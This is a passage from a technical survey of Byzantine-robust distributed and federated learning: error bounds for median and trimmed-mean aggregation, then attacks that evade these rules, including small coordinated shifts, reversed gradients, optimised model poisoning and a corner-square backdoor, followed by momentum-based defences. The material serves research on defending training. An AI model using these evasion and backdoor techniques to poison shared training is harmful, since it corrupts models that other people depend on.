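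Sub-exponential gradients keep this range narrow. The error of the most extreme honest average exceeds $\sigma/\sqrt n$ by only a logarithmic factor. The trimmed mean differs from the honest average because it includes up to $\alpha m$ false values and leaves out up to $2\beta m$ honest ones. Each of these values has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and together they make up a fraction of order $\beta$ of the reports, so they change the result by order $\beta/\sqrt n$. The honest average has an error of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$ and is unbiased however skewed the data are, so no separate $1/n$ term appears. The $\beta/\sqrt n$ term already includes any bias from discarding more informative values on one side than on the other.

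A false value that survives trimming can be as bad as the worst honest one, so the proof for the trimmed mean has to bound the worst honest value. This requires a stricter assumption than the median does, because the median depends only on the middle of the distribution.

### A bound for every parameter vector at once

The argument so far applies to parameters fixed before the data are drawn. Because the workers reuse their data and the attackers can steer training, the bound must hold simultaneously for all parameters in $\mathcal{W}$, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis of the geometric median.

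The proof covers $\mathcal{W}$ with a fine grid, so that every permitted parameter vector is close to a grid point. The argument above applies at each grid point because the parameters there are fixed. The probability that it fails anywhere on the grid is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at the individual points. Between grid points, the honest gradients change only slightly because of smoothness. The median always lies between two of the ordered honest values, so the range that contains it also changes only slightly, even if the Byzantine workers send completely different values at every point.

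A grid with 100 steps along each of ten dimensions has $10^{20}$ points. The probability of a large error at any one point falls exponentially as the permitted error grows, so a bound that covers every point needs only a modest increase in that error. The increase depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is proportional to the dimension $d$. In the bound for a single entry, the sampling term grows from $1/\sqrt{nm}$ to about $\sqrt{d \log(nm)/(nm)}$. The percentile argument for the median must also allow for this larger fluctuation, so the median theorem requires many more workers than parameters.

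### From a good gradient to a good model

The rest of the proof uses only the fact that the server's gradient is within $\Delta$ of the true one at every permitted point, so it does not involve Byzantine workers.

For a strongly convex loss, a step of size $1/L$ along the true gradient multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by at most $1 - \lambda/(L+\lambda)$. The error in the gradient can add at most $\Delta/L$ to that distance, and moving to the nearest point in $\mathcal{W}$ never increases it. The parameters get closer to $w^*$ until the shrinkage and the gradient error balance, and they end up within $2\Delta/\lambda$ of $w^*$.

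For instance, let $\lambda = 1$, $L = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.006$, where $\Delta$ is roughly the sum of the median's three terms for the 40 workers above. The effect of the starting point halves about every seven rounds. If training starts at distance 1, this effect is below 0.01 after 50 rounds, and the radius of the ball is at most 0.012. Further rounds improve the result little, because the attackers can keep the parameters moving inside the ball.

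The conclusions are weaker for other losses. Yin and colleagues proved six theorems, one for each combination of the two aggregation rules with three kinds of loss. The rule determines the gradient error $\Delta$, and the effect of that error on the model depends on the loss.

| Population loss | Guarantee | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Distance to the minimum of order $\Delta$ | Order $\log(1/\Delta)$ |
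| Convex | Population loss above the minimum by order $\Delta$ | Order $1/\Delta$ |
| Smooth, not convex | Gradient of length at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta$ in some round | Order $1/\Delta^2$ |

The guarantee for merely convex losses is weaker than the one in the first row, although both are of order $\Delta$. The first row bounds the distance to the minimum, while the convex guarantee bounds the excess loss. A strongly convex loss is nearly flat close to its minimum, so a distance of order $\Delta$ means an excess loss of order $\Delta^2$.

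For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the proof tracks the loss instead of the distance. Whenever the true gradient is longer than $\sqrt2\,\Delta$, a step lowers the loss by at least $\Delta^2/(2L)$. The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the gradient's length must reach $\sqrt2\,\Delta$ or less within a number of rounds of order $1/\Delta^2$. The guarantee cannot be much stronger, because when the true gradient is shorter than $\Delta$, a vector of zeros is within the permitted error and training may stop.

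A short gradient does not guarantee a good model, because the gradient is also short near a *saddle point*, where the loss is flat but still falls in some direction. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine workers can hold training near a saddle point even if the server uses a robust rule. Their method pushes the parameters in a random direction whenever the gradient becomes short, runs robust gradient descent from there, and measures how far the parameters move. If the parameters move far, the original point was not a minimum, and training continues.

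### Why no algorithm can do better

Yin and colleagues derived their lower bound, which applies to every possible algorithm, from one of the simplest learning problems, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. This is a special case of training with the loss $f(w; z) = \frac12\|w - z\|^2$, which is strongly convex and whose expected value is smallest when $w$ equals the mean. A lower bound on the error of mean estimation therefore also applies to any algorithm meant to handle all strongly convex losses.

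Imagine two possible worlds. In one, the data have mean $\mu_1$, and in the other, $\mu_2$. The standard deviation is $\sigma$ in both. If the two means are close together, a worker's $n$ data points look much the same in either world. The difference between the two distributions of $n$ data points, measured by the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), is at most

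$$\frac{\sqrt n\,|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{2\sigma}.$$

Each worker is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$. In each world, the Byzantine workers make up data sets of the kinds that are more common in the other. When the distance above is no more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, there are enough of them that the server receives reports with exactly the same distribution in both worlds. The server then cannot distinguish the two worlds, so any number it outputs is wrong by at least half of $|\mu_1 - \mu_2|$ in one of them. This attack works for $|\mu_1 - \mu_2|$ up to $2\sigma\alpha/((1-\alpha)\sqrt n)$, so an error of at least $\sigma\alpha/\sqrt n$ is unavoidable.

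The argument does not depend on the number of workers, so even infinitely many would not help. Neither would unlimited computing power, or having the workers send all their raw data instead of gradients.

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) reached the same lower bound on error for coin flips a few months earlier. In its construction, if every worker flips the same coin 1,500 times and 5% of the workers lie, no number of workers is enough to tell whether the coin comes up heads with probability 0.49954 or 0.50046. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) credits Yin and colleagues with the first statistical lower bound for distributed estimation under Byzantine attack, which is fair if the coin problem counts as a separate problem.

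The sampling term has a more familiar origin. Estimating a mean with $d$ entries from $nm$ honest data points already leaves an error of order $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$. Taken together, any algorithm has an error of at least order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}$$

with some constant probability. As a function of $\alpha$, $n$ and $m$, the trimmed mean matches this whenever $\beta$ is of the same order as $\alpha$. The median matches it whenever its skewness term is no larger than one of the other two, which is the case if each worker has at least as many data points as there are workers, or if $\alpha$ is at least $1/\sqrt n$.

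Later lower bounds concern other quantities. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives lower bounds on the number of gradients an algorithm must request and on the error that never vanishes when honest workers hold different kinds of data.

### What bounded skewness buys

The floor would be higher without the assumption of bounded skewness. Suppose that one data point in 30,000 has a gradient 173 times the standard deviation. With 1,500 data points per worker, about 5% of the workers hold such a point. If no such points exist but 5% of the workers are Byzantine, those workers can report having seen one. The server cannot distinguish this from the case where the rare points are real and everyone is honest. The true means in the two cases differ by $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, or $0.0058\sigma$, which is more than four times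 $\sigma\alpha/\sqrt n$.

The absolute skewness in this example is about 173, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution, so a theorem that assumes a moderate bound on skewness does not cover it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, assume only that the variance of the gradient is bounded in every direction, and they prove that the best possible error under this assumption is of order $\sqrt{\alpha/n + d/(nm)}$. They consider bounded skewness and sub-exponential tails hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. If they are right, the older factor of $\sqrt\alpha$ is sometimes correct, and the improvement to $\alpha$ depends on whether the data satisfy conditions such as bounded skewness.

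### The number of parameters

The rates look less optimal once they include $d$. In their follow-up on saddle points, Yin and colleagues wrote them out for gradients whose entries each have noise of a fixed size:

| | Byzantine term | Sampling term | Skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $\alpha\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ | $d/\sqrt{nm}$ | $\sqrt d/n$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha d/\sqrt n$ | $d/\sqrt{nm}$ | none |
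| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\alpha/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt d/\sqrt{nm}$ | none |

For a model with 10,000 parameters, the median's Byzantine term is 100 times the lower bound. At least this part of the gap comes from the rule rather than the proof, because attackers can shift every entry by order $\alpha/\sqrt n$ in the same round, and $d$ such shifts add up to a vector $\sqrt d$ times as long. Zhu and colleagues note that the geometric median has the same problem. Under their assumption, any method that uses one of these three rules has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{\alpha d/n}$.

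Better rules look at all the entries together. If a group of workers shifts many entries at once, their reports lie far out in one direction, which makes the overall spread of the reports unusually large in that direction. *Filtering* finds the direction with the largest spread, removes or down-weights the reports that lie far out along it, and repeats this until no direction stands out. Its error in the follow-up paper is of order $\sqrt\alpha/\sqrt n + \sqrt d/\sqrt{nm}$. The Byzantine term, $\sqrt\alpha/\sqrt n$, no longer grows with the number of parameters $d$, but its factor $\alpha$ has become $\sqrt\alpha$. The bound for filtering has the smaller Byzantine term once $d$ exceeds $1/\alpha$, which is 20 parameters when 5% of the workers are Byzantine.

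Filtering takes much more computation. Zhu and colleagues give the server's computation in the basic version as order $\alpha m^2 d^3$, and for a million parameters $d^3$ alone is $10^{18}$. They point to faster solvers that would reduce this to about $md$, the same as for the median.

Another way to limit the attackers' influence is to assume that most parameters are zero. If only $s$ of them are nonzero, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* obtains an error of order $\sqrt{s \log d/N} + \alpha\sqrt{s/n}$, where $N$ is the total number of data points. Its methods still build on the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. With 20 nonzero parameters out of 10,000, the attackers' influence is 4.5 times as large as with a single parameter, instead of 100 times.

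### Choosing between the median and the trimmed mean

The median has no parameter to set, so the server does not have to know how many workers are Byzantine, provided that they are a minority and there are enough honest ones. The gradients may also have fairly heavy tails. For the trimmed mean, the server must choose $\beta$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, false values can survive the trimming and the guarantee no longer holds. If $\beta$ is much larger than $\alpha$, the server discards good data. With 40 workers of whom 5% are Byzantine, a cautious $\beta$ of 0.25 raises the Byzantine term from 0.0013 to 0.0065. The total is then 0.0105, compared with 0.0060 for the median.

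The trimmed mean's advantage over the median is clearest when many workers hold little data each, as in federated learning on phones. With a million phones, 1% of them Byzantine, and 100 data points per phone, the Byzantine term is 0.001 and the sampling term is 0.0001, but the median's skewness term is 0.01. The median's bound is therefore about ten times the bound for a trimmed mean with a well-chosen trimming fraction. This comparison assumes that all the phones' data come from one distribution, which is rarely true in practice.

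The rates also omit a constant factor that matters when there are few attackers. Without any Byzantine workers, the median of normally distributed reports has a variance $\pi/2$ times that of their mean, so the server needs about 57% more data for the same accuracy. A trimmed mean that discards only a few reports needs far less extra data. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference*, give the median's efficiency relative to the mean as $2/\pi$, or 0.637, and recover most of the loss.

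Tu and colleagues' estimator places several thresholds symmetrically around the median and counts how many reports fall below each one. It adjusts the median down if the counts are higher than a normal distribution would produce, and up if they are lower. Each report adds at most one to each count, however extreme it is, so a Byzantine worker has limited influence. Five thresholds raise the efficiency above 0.9, and many thresholds bring it close to $3/\pi$, or 0.955. Given enough data per worker, the error still has the optimal order $\alpha/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt{nm}$ for a single parameter. But placing the thresholds requires knowing how noisy an honest report is, which Tu and colleagues estimate from the server's own data, assuming that data is uncorrupted.

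## Yin et al. 2018: the one-round method, the experiments and the limits

Robust gradient descent moves a vector from every worker to the server in every round, and the example with $\lambda = 1$ and $L = 10$ took about 50 rounds. Over a slow network, this traffic can cost more than the computation. Yin and colleagues therefore also studied a method with a single round:

1. Each honest worker finds the parameters that minimise its own average loss and sends them to the server. A Byzantine worker sends whatever it likes.
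2. The server outputs the coordinate-wise median of the $m$ parameter vectors.

Feng and colleagues' 2014 method has the same structure but uses the geometric median, and their error bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$. For quadratic losses, Yin and colleagues proved that the one-round median has an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt{nm} + 1/n$, the same order as for median-based gradient descent. With 100 machines, all honest, and 10,000 data points on each, Yin and colleagues' expression is 0.0011 and Feng and colleagues' is 0.01, ignoring constants.

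### Why the proof covers only quadratic losses

The percentile argument for the median works if the honest reports are roughly normal around the true value. The Berry–Esseen theorem applies directly to a gradient because a gradient is an average over $n$ data points. The parameters that minimise a worker's loss are usually not an average, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

A quadratic loss has the form $f(w; z) = \frac12 w^\top H w + p^\top w + c$, where the data point $z$ determines the matrix $H$, the vector $p$ and the number $c$. Worker $i$'s average loss has the same form with the averages $H_i$ and $p_i$, and its minimum is at $-H_i^{-1}p_i$. In linear regression with one parameter, where the model predicts $y$ as $wx$, this is

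$$\hat w_i = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2},$$

a ratio of two averages. When $n$ is large, both averages are close to their expected values, and over such a short range the ratio is almost a straight-line function of them. The worker's solution therefore behaves like an average, apart from a remainder of order $1/n$. Yin and colleagues used a version of the Berry–Esseen theorem for smooth functions of averages to make this precise. For most other losses, including the logistic loss, no such formula exists.

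The theorem also assumes that each honest worker's own loss is strongly convex, so that it has one minimum. In linear regression, each worker therefore needs at least as many data points as there are parameters.

Wang, Zhu and Zhu (2023), in *Byzantine-robust distributed one-step estimation*, handle more general losses by adding communication. The server first combines the workers' solutions using an estimator related to the median but more efficient. It then uses the same estimator to combine the workers' gradients and second derivatives at the combined solution, and takes a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. The matrix of second derivatives has $d^2$ entries, so the method suits models with few parameters.

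### Experiments on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested their methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by dividing its 60,000 training images randomly and equally among the workers. In the gradient descent experiments, Byzantine workers replaced every label $y$ with $9 - y$, so a 0 became a 9, and computed gradients as an honest worker would. In the one-round experiment, the Byzantine workers drew every label at random, so about a tenth of their labels were still correct.

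The following table gives the accuracy on test images, in per cent. The trimmed mean uses a $\beta$ equal to the true Byzantine fraction.

| Experiment | Mean, no attack | Mean, attack | Median, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 workers Byzantine | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
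| One-round logistic regression, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the robust rules recover almost all of the 11 points that the mean loses. The median does less well on the convolutional network, a neural network for images, where it remains 6.9 points below the mean's accuracy without an attack. Yin and colleagues did not run the robust rules without an attack, so it is unclear how much of this gap the attackers caused. Each worker computed its gradient on a tenth of its data in each round. With ten workers, the median of each entry depends on only the two middle reports, while the trimmed mean averages eight, which probably explains part of its lead over the median.

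The attack is also mild. When the server takes the mean of the gradients, the first experiment amounts to ordinary training on 60,000 images, 3,000 of which have wrong labels. The Byzantine workers do not coordinate or look at the honest gradients, although the theorems allow for both. From 2018 onwards, researchers designed attacks that get past these rules. Dividing the images at random gives every worker the same mix of digits, as the theorems assume, whereas real data differ from user to user.

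### What the theorems cover

The logistic regression model has 7,850 parameters: a weight for each of 784 pixels and each of ten digits, plus ten constants. The median theorem applies only if the Byzantine fraction, a skewness term of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the following quantity add up to less than one half:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\alpha)\,m}\,\log\left(1 + \hat L D\, nm\right)}.$$

Here $D$ is the diameter of the permitted set $\mathcal{W}$, and $\hat L$ measures the smoothness of the loss. If $\hat L D = 1$, the logarithm is 11 and the square root is about 48 for the run with 40 workers. Reducing the square root to less than one half would take more than 360,000 workers, six times the number of images. With 40 workers and this much data, the theorem would not cover even a model with a single parameter.

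The condition is demanding because the bound must hold at every parameter vector the attackers might steer training to. In the one-round method, the workers solve their problems only once, so the attackers cannot steer training. The corresponding condition for that method depends on $d$ only through a logarithm, but the theorem does not apply to the logistic loss.

The theorem for the trimmed mean does not require a minimum number of workers. But its error bound is proportional to $d$, while the lower bound grows only with $\sqrt d$. The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from bounding the honest workers' errors at all permitted parameter vectors at once.

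Let $v$ be the scale of the noise in one entry of the gradient at one data point. With the constants from the proof and $\hat L D = 1$ again, the error bound for the server's gradient in the 40-worker run is about $790v$. The gradient from a single image would typically be within $89v$ of the true one, which is a smaller error than the bound guarantees. The theorems describe how the error scales with $\alpha$, $n$ and $m$, but they do not explain why the rules worked in these experiments.

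### False minima near saddle points

In their follow-up on saddle points, Yin and colleagues give two small examples of how attackers can stop training far from any minimum.

The first is the loss $F(w) = (w^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima of zero at $w = \pm 1$ and a local maximum of 0.25 at $w = 0$. Its gradient, $w^3 - w$, is at most $\Delta$ in size when $w$ is within $\Delta$ of zero. Attackers who can shift the server's gradient by up to $\Delta$ can therefore make it zero there, which stops training. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the loss then stays at 0.245 or more. If training starts at a random point between −0.5 and 0.5, the attackers can stop it this way with probability 0.2. For the convex loss $(w-1)^2$, the same attackers can add at most an amount of order $\Delta$ to the final loss.

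The second example shows why a small random push, the usual remedy, fails. Near the origin, the loss is $\frac12 w_1^2 - \frac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2$, which falls as $w_2$ moves away from zero. Without attackers, almost any push grows in later rounds until training leaves the saddle point. But attackers can cancel the second entry of the gradient wherever $|w_2| \le \Delta/\lambda$, so a push of length $\Delta/\lambda$ or less always fails. A push to a random point within twice that radius fails with probability 0.61, and five such independent pushes all fail with probability 0.08.

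Yin and colleagues' method, ByzantinePGD, therefore uses larger pushes and repeats them. If the loss is smooth and its curvature changes gradually, the method ends at a point where the gradient's length is at most $4\Delta$ and the loss curves downwards by at most order $\Delta^{2/5}$ in any direction, ignoring logarithms and the number of parameters. It takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ rounds. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm given only gradients with errors of up to $\Delta$ can guarantee a gradient shorter than $\Delta/2$ or a downward curvature below $\Delta^{1/2}/2$. Whether $\Delta^{2/5}$ can be improved to $\Delta^{1/2}$ remained open.

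The curvature bound also contains a factor of 1,900, which Yin and colleagues did not try to reduce. The smoothness constant already limits how sharply a smooth loss can curve downwards, and the stated bound is tighter than that limit only when $\Delta$ is below about $10^{-12}$.

### Reducing the dependence on dimension

In *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, Su and Xu (2018) applied filtering to gradient descent a few weeks after Yin and colleagues' first paper. Later results relaxed their assumptions. The rates below omit constants and logarithms.

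| Method | Error | Main assumptions | Byzantine fraction tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Xu, filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + \sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | Strongly convex loss, sub-exponential gradients, $d$ at most of order $\sqrt{nm}$ | Some constant |
| Yin and colleagues, filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + \sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | Gradients with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's; the loss may be non-convex | Up to 1/4 |
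| Zhu and colleagues, filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + d/\sqrt{nm}$ | Gradients with bounded variance in every direction | Below 1/2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, bucketing and filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + \sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | Gradients with bounded variance in every direction | Some constant |

*Bucketing* resembles Chen and colleagues' grouping of workers. The server randomly divides the workers' vectors into buckets, averages each bucket, and filters the averages. Zhu and colleagues' theorem uses 24 buckets for 1,000 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, if the permitted failure probability is 1%. Bucketing improves the sampling term from $d/\sqrt{nm}$ to $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$, but their proof does not show that the method works when nearly half the workers are Byzantine.

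Zhu and colleagues also tested their methods with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. Plain filtering performed well against every attack, while the median and the trimmed mean each failed against at least one. Bucketing did worse than plain filtering, despite its better rate.

In these experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a slightly different rule from the one in the theorems. Finding the direction of largest spread for the whole model took too much computation, so they divided the parameters into blocks of 1,000 and filtered each block separately. Attackers can then shift every block a little, and the errors in $K$ blocks can combine into an error $\sqrt K$ times as long as the error in one block. For a million parameters, this factor is about 32, compared with 1,000 for a rule that handles each entry separately. Zhu and colleagues left open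 whether a simple rule could combine the optimal rate with computing time proportional to $md$ and a high tolerance for Byzantine workers.

Much of the later theory does not show the dependence on $d$. Its robustness measures, like Bareilles and colleagues' $\kappa^\star$, compare a rule's squared error with the spread of the honest vectors. The spread sums the variation over all $d$ entries, so the permitted error can grow with $d$ even if the ratio stays fixed. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) note in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that such definitions obscure the role of dimension, although dimension-independent errors are achievable.

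### Sparse softmax regression

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied multiclass logistic regression, the kind of model Yin and colleagues had trained on digits, under the assumption that most parameters are zero. Each class has at most $s$ nonzero weights out of $d$.

In each round, the workers send their gradients to one trusted machine, which also has data. This machine aggregates the gradients by the median or the trimmed mean, then fits the model to its own data, with a correction that makes the gradient of its loss at the current parameters equal to the aggregate. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes small ones to exactly zero. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* had used the same procedure for regression and support vector machines, another type of classifier.

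With $K$ classes and a trimming fraction of the same order as $\alpha$, the error for the trimmed mean is of order

$$K^{5/2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{s\log(Kd)}{nm}} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{s\log(Kd)}{n}}\right).$$

The number of parameters now enters only through a logarithm, but the factor $K^{5/2}$ is already 316 for ten classes. The theorem assumes inputs with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and requires $n$ to be at least of order $m\,s^4 K^{12} (\log d)^6 \log(Kd)$.

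Wang and colleagues tested the method on 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4, with 126 inputs and three classes. When two of ten workers were Byzantine, the mean gave 26.8% accuracy and both robust rules gave 75.1%. Training on all the data in one place, without attackers, gave 74.5%. Each worker held fewer than 7,000 positions, whereas the expression for the minimum $n$ comes to about $4 \times 10^{11}$ even with $s = 1$. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this expression, but the constant would have to be tiny for the result to cover this experiment.

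Both sparse-learning papers list adapting to an unknown Byzantine fraction as an open problem, along with data that differ between workers.

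## Attacks that pass the robust rules, and the use of momentum, from 2018

The Byzantine workers in Yin and colleagues' experiments trained on wrong labels and otherwise followed the protocol. From 2018 onwards, researchers designed false reports tailored to the server's aggregation rule, and these did far more damage. These attacks are consistent with the earlier theorems because a robust rule only keeps the server's gradient within some distance $\Delta$ of the true one, and a good attack moves it that far in a harmful direction every round.

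### Why removing outliers is not enough

A rule that removes outliers can only remove reports that are more unusual than the noise in honest reports would explain, so a false report within the range of honest ones passes.

Suppose the honest workers' reports of one gradient entry follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth of all workers are Byzantine, and they all report a value one standard deviation above the honest mean. About 16% of the honest workers report something even higher, so the false values do not stand out. With many workers, the false values shift the plain mean by 0.20, the trimmed mean (with $\beta = 0.2$) by 0.31 and the median by 0.32.

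The robust rules do worse than the plain mean here. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest fifths of the reports. The lowest fifth is entirely honest, but the highest fifth includes false reports, so the server discards more honest low values than honest high ones, and the average of the rest moves up.

A single shift of 0.32 does little harm, but the attackers' shift has the same sign every round, while honest errors vary and mostly cancel. Over 100 rounds with 50 workers, the median's random errors typically add up to about 2, and the attackers' shifts add up to 32. The parameters drift until the true gradient is large enough to counteract the shift.

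### Bulyan and the leeway that grows with dimension

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) pointed out that rules based on distances between whole vectors, such as Krum, accept larger manipulations from attackers as the number of parameters grows.

If the noise in each of the $d$ entries of an honest gradient has standard deviation $\sigma$, two honest gradients lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, because small differences across the entries add up. A false gradient that equals the honest average except for an error of $a$ in one entry lies about $\sqrt{d\sigma^2 + a^2}$ from an honest one. This is no more than the distance between two honest gradients if $a \le \sigma\sqrt d$. In a model with a million parameters, one entry can therefore be wrong by 1,000 standard deviations while the false gradient is about as close to the honest gradients as they are to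 each other. Such an error can steer a neural network towards a useless model, even if training converges.

The paper's experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, attacked three rules: Krum, one based on the geometric median, and one that searches for the most tightly clustered subset of vectors. They did not include the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, which would stop a single huge error because they limit each entry separately.

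The paper's own rule, *Bulyan*, combines the two approaches:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected vector each time, until it has $m - 2b$ vectors.
2. For each entry, it averages the $m - 4b$ selected values that lie closest to their median.

The second step removes a huge value that Krum has let through in a single entry. But Bulyan needs $m \ge 4b + 3$, so fewer than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine. It also discards many of the honest workers' values. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, it selects 27 vectors and then averages only three values per entry. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), Bulyan's guarantee also requires the same condition as Krum's, that the true gradient be many times as long as the noise in one report.

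### Hiding inside the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, attacked Krum, Bulyan and a trimmed mean with small shifts in every parameter. Earlier attacks assumed the attackers could read every worker's reports. In this attack, they instead estimate the mean and spread of the honest workers' reports from their own workers' data, which works because all workers draw data from the same distribution.

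Their CIFAR-10 model had about a million parameters and reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the 51 workers shifted all their parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% with the plain mean, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative falls, since accuracy can't drop 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The model trained with Krum would then have had about 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

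The order of these results fits the calculation above, in which the plain mean suffered least. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean alone because its first step can increase the share of false vectors. Krum did worst because it outputs a single vector, which can be a false one. Its accuracy fell by a third when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. The experiment used Bulyan's version of the trimmed mean, which keeps the values nearest the median. Baruch and colleagues expected similar results for Yin and colleagues' version, but tested neither that version nor the plain median.

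The damage also depends on how much honest workers disagree. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 82.4% on handwritten digits. Classifying digits is easier, so honest workers soon agree and one standard deviation is a smaller distance.

Attackers can use the same room to plant a *backdoor*, a pattern in the input that makes the model give an answer of their choice. With 24% of the workers Byzantine and a trimmed mean at the server, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attackers' answer for 80.7% of images with a bright square in one corner. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 55.6%, only four points lower than without an attack, so the server's owner would have little reason to suspect one. With the plain mean, the backdoor worked on only 7.3% of the images, but the plain mean is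 still not a sensible defence, because a single huge vector defeats it.

### Reversing the update

Training makes progress only if the angle between the server's vector and the true gradient is less than 90 degrees. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argued that bounding the distance between the two vectors does not ensure this. Near a minimum, the true gradient is short, so a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

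In one of their examples, three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two Byzantine workers report −2 and −4. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

Large reversed vectors fail against Krum because they are far from everything else, but small ones work. Suppose six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all report −0.1. The false reports are identical and the two lowest honest reports are close to them, so Krum outputs −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

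Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They made as many workers Byzantine as each rule permits, which is 12 for the median and 11 for Krum. The median failed when the Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Krum failed when the reversed gradients were small.

They explain the good results in earlier experiments by saying that the attacks were not suited to the rules being tested. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested reversed vectors, but theirs were very long, and Krum excludes such vectors. Flipped labels, which Yin and colleagues used, probably produce false values both above and below the honest ones, so their effects on a median partly cancel.

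However, 12 attackers out of 25 workers is a severe test. If the attackers all report values below the honest ones, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest reports. If honest reports are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 1.67 standard deviations below their mean. This is about five times as far as attackers could shift the median if they made up a fifth of the workers.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

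Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given the server's rule, the attackers look for the false reports that push the model farthest against the direction it would otherwise have moved.

The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The mix of classes in the data differed somewhat among the honest workers. The table gives the model's test error rate, as a percentage, before and after an attack by workers who knew the aggregation rule but no data except their own.

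| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 14 → 72 | 12 → 23 | 13 → 19 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 11 → 75 | 6 → 14 | 6 → 28 |
| Clothing images, neural network | 16 → 90 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
| Tissue images, neural network | 29 → 73 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 57 |
| Breast cancer records, neural network | 3 → 17 | 2 → 14 | 3 → 17 |

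Krum again did worst overall, while the trimmed mean and the median each did better on some tasks. Attackers who also knew the honest workers' reports raised the errors in the first row to 80%, 52% and 29%. Flipped labels had almost no effect there, raising the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 13%. A rule's success against flipped labels is therefore poor evidence of its robustness.

Fang and colleagues note that the optimal error rates of the trimmed mean and the median ignore constant factors, and that a factor of 100 makes a great difference to a model in use.

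Fang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server tests the reports on its own validation data and discards those that increase the loss most, before applying a robust rule. This stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean in some experiments, but was not effective against the one designed for Krum.

### Why the server needs a memory

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all use only the current round's reports. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this is a weakness in itself. For any method whose result is unaffected by shuffling the workers' names in each round, there is a strongly convex problem on which the error never disappears.

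A false report can look like an honest report from an unusual batch of data. Some honest workers draw unusual batches in every round, but which workers do so changes from round to round. The attackers are the same workers each time, and their reports are biased in the same direction. Only a method that links each worker's reports across rounds can use this difference.

The argument holds only if the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed. If attackers could take over different workers in each round, a worker's history would give no information about its next report. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound would then apply to all methods, including those with memory.

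Their remedy changes what the workers send. Each honest worker reports a running average of its own gradients, called its *momentum*. If $g_i^t$ is worker $i$'s gradient in round $t$, it sends

$$u_i^t = (1 - \theta)\, g_i^t + \theta\, u_i^{t-1},$$

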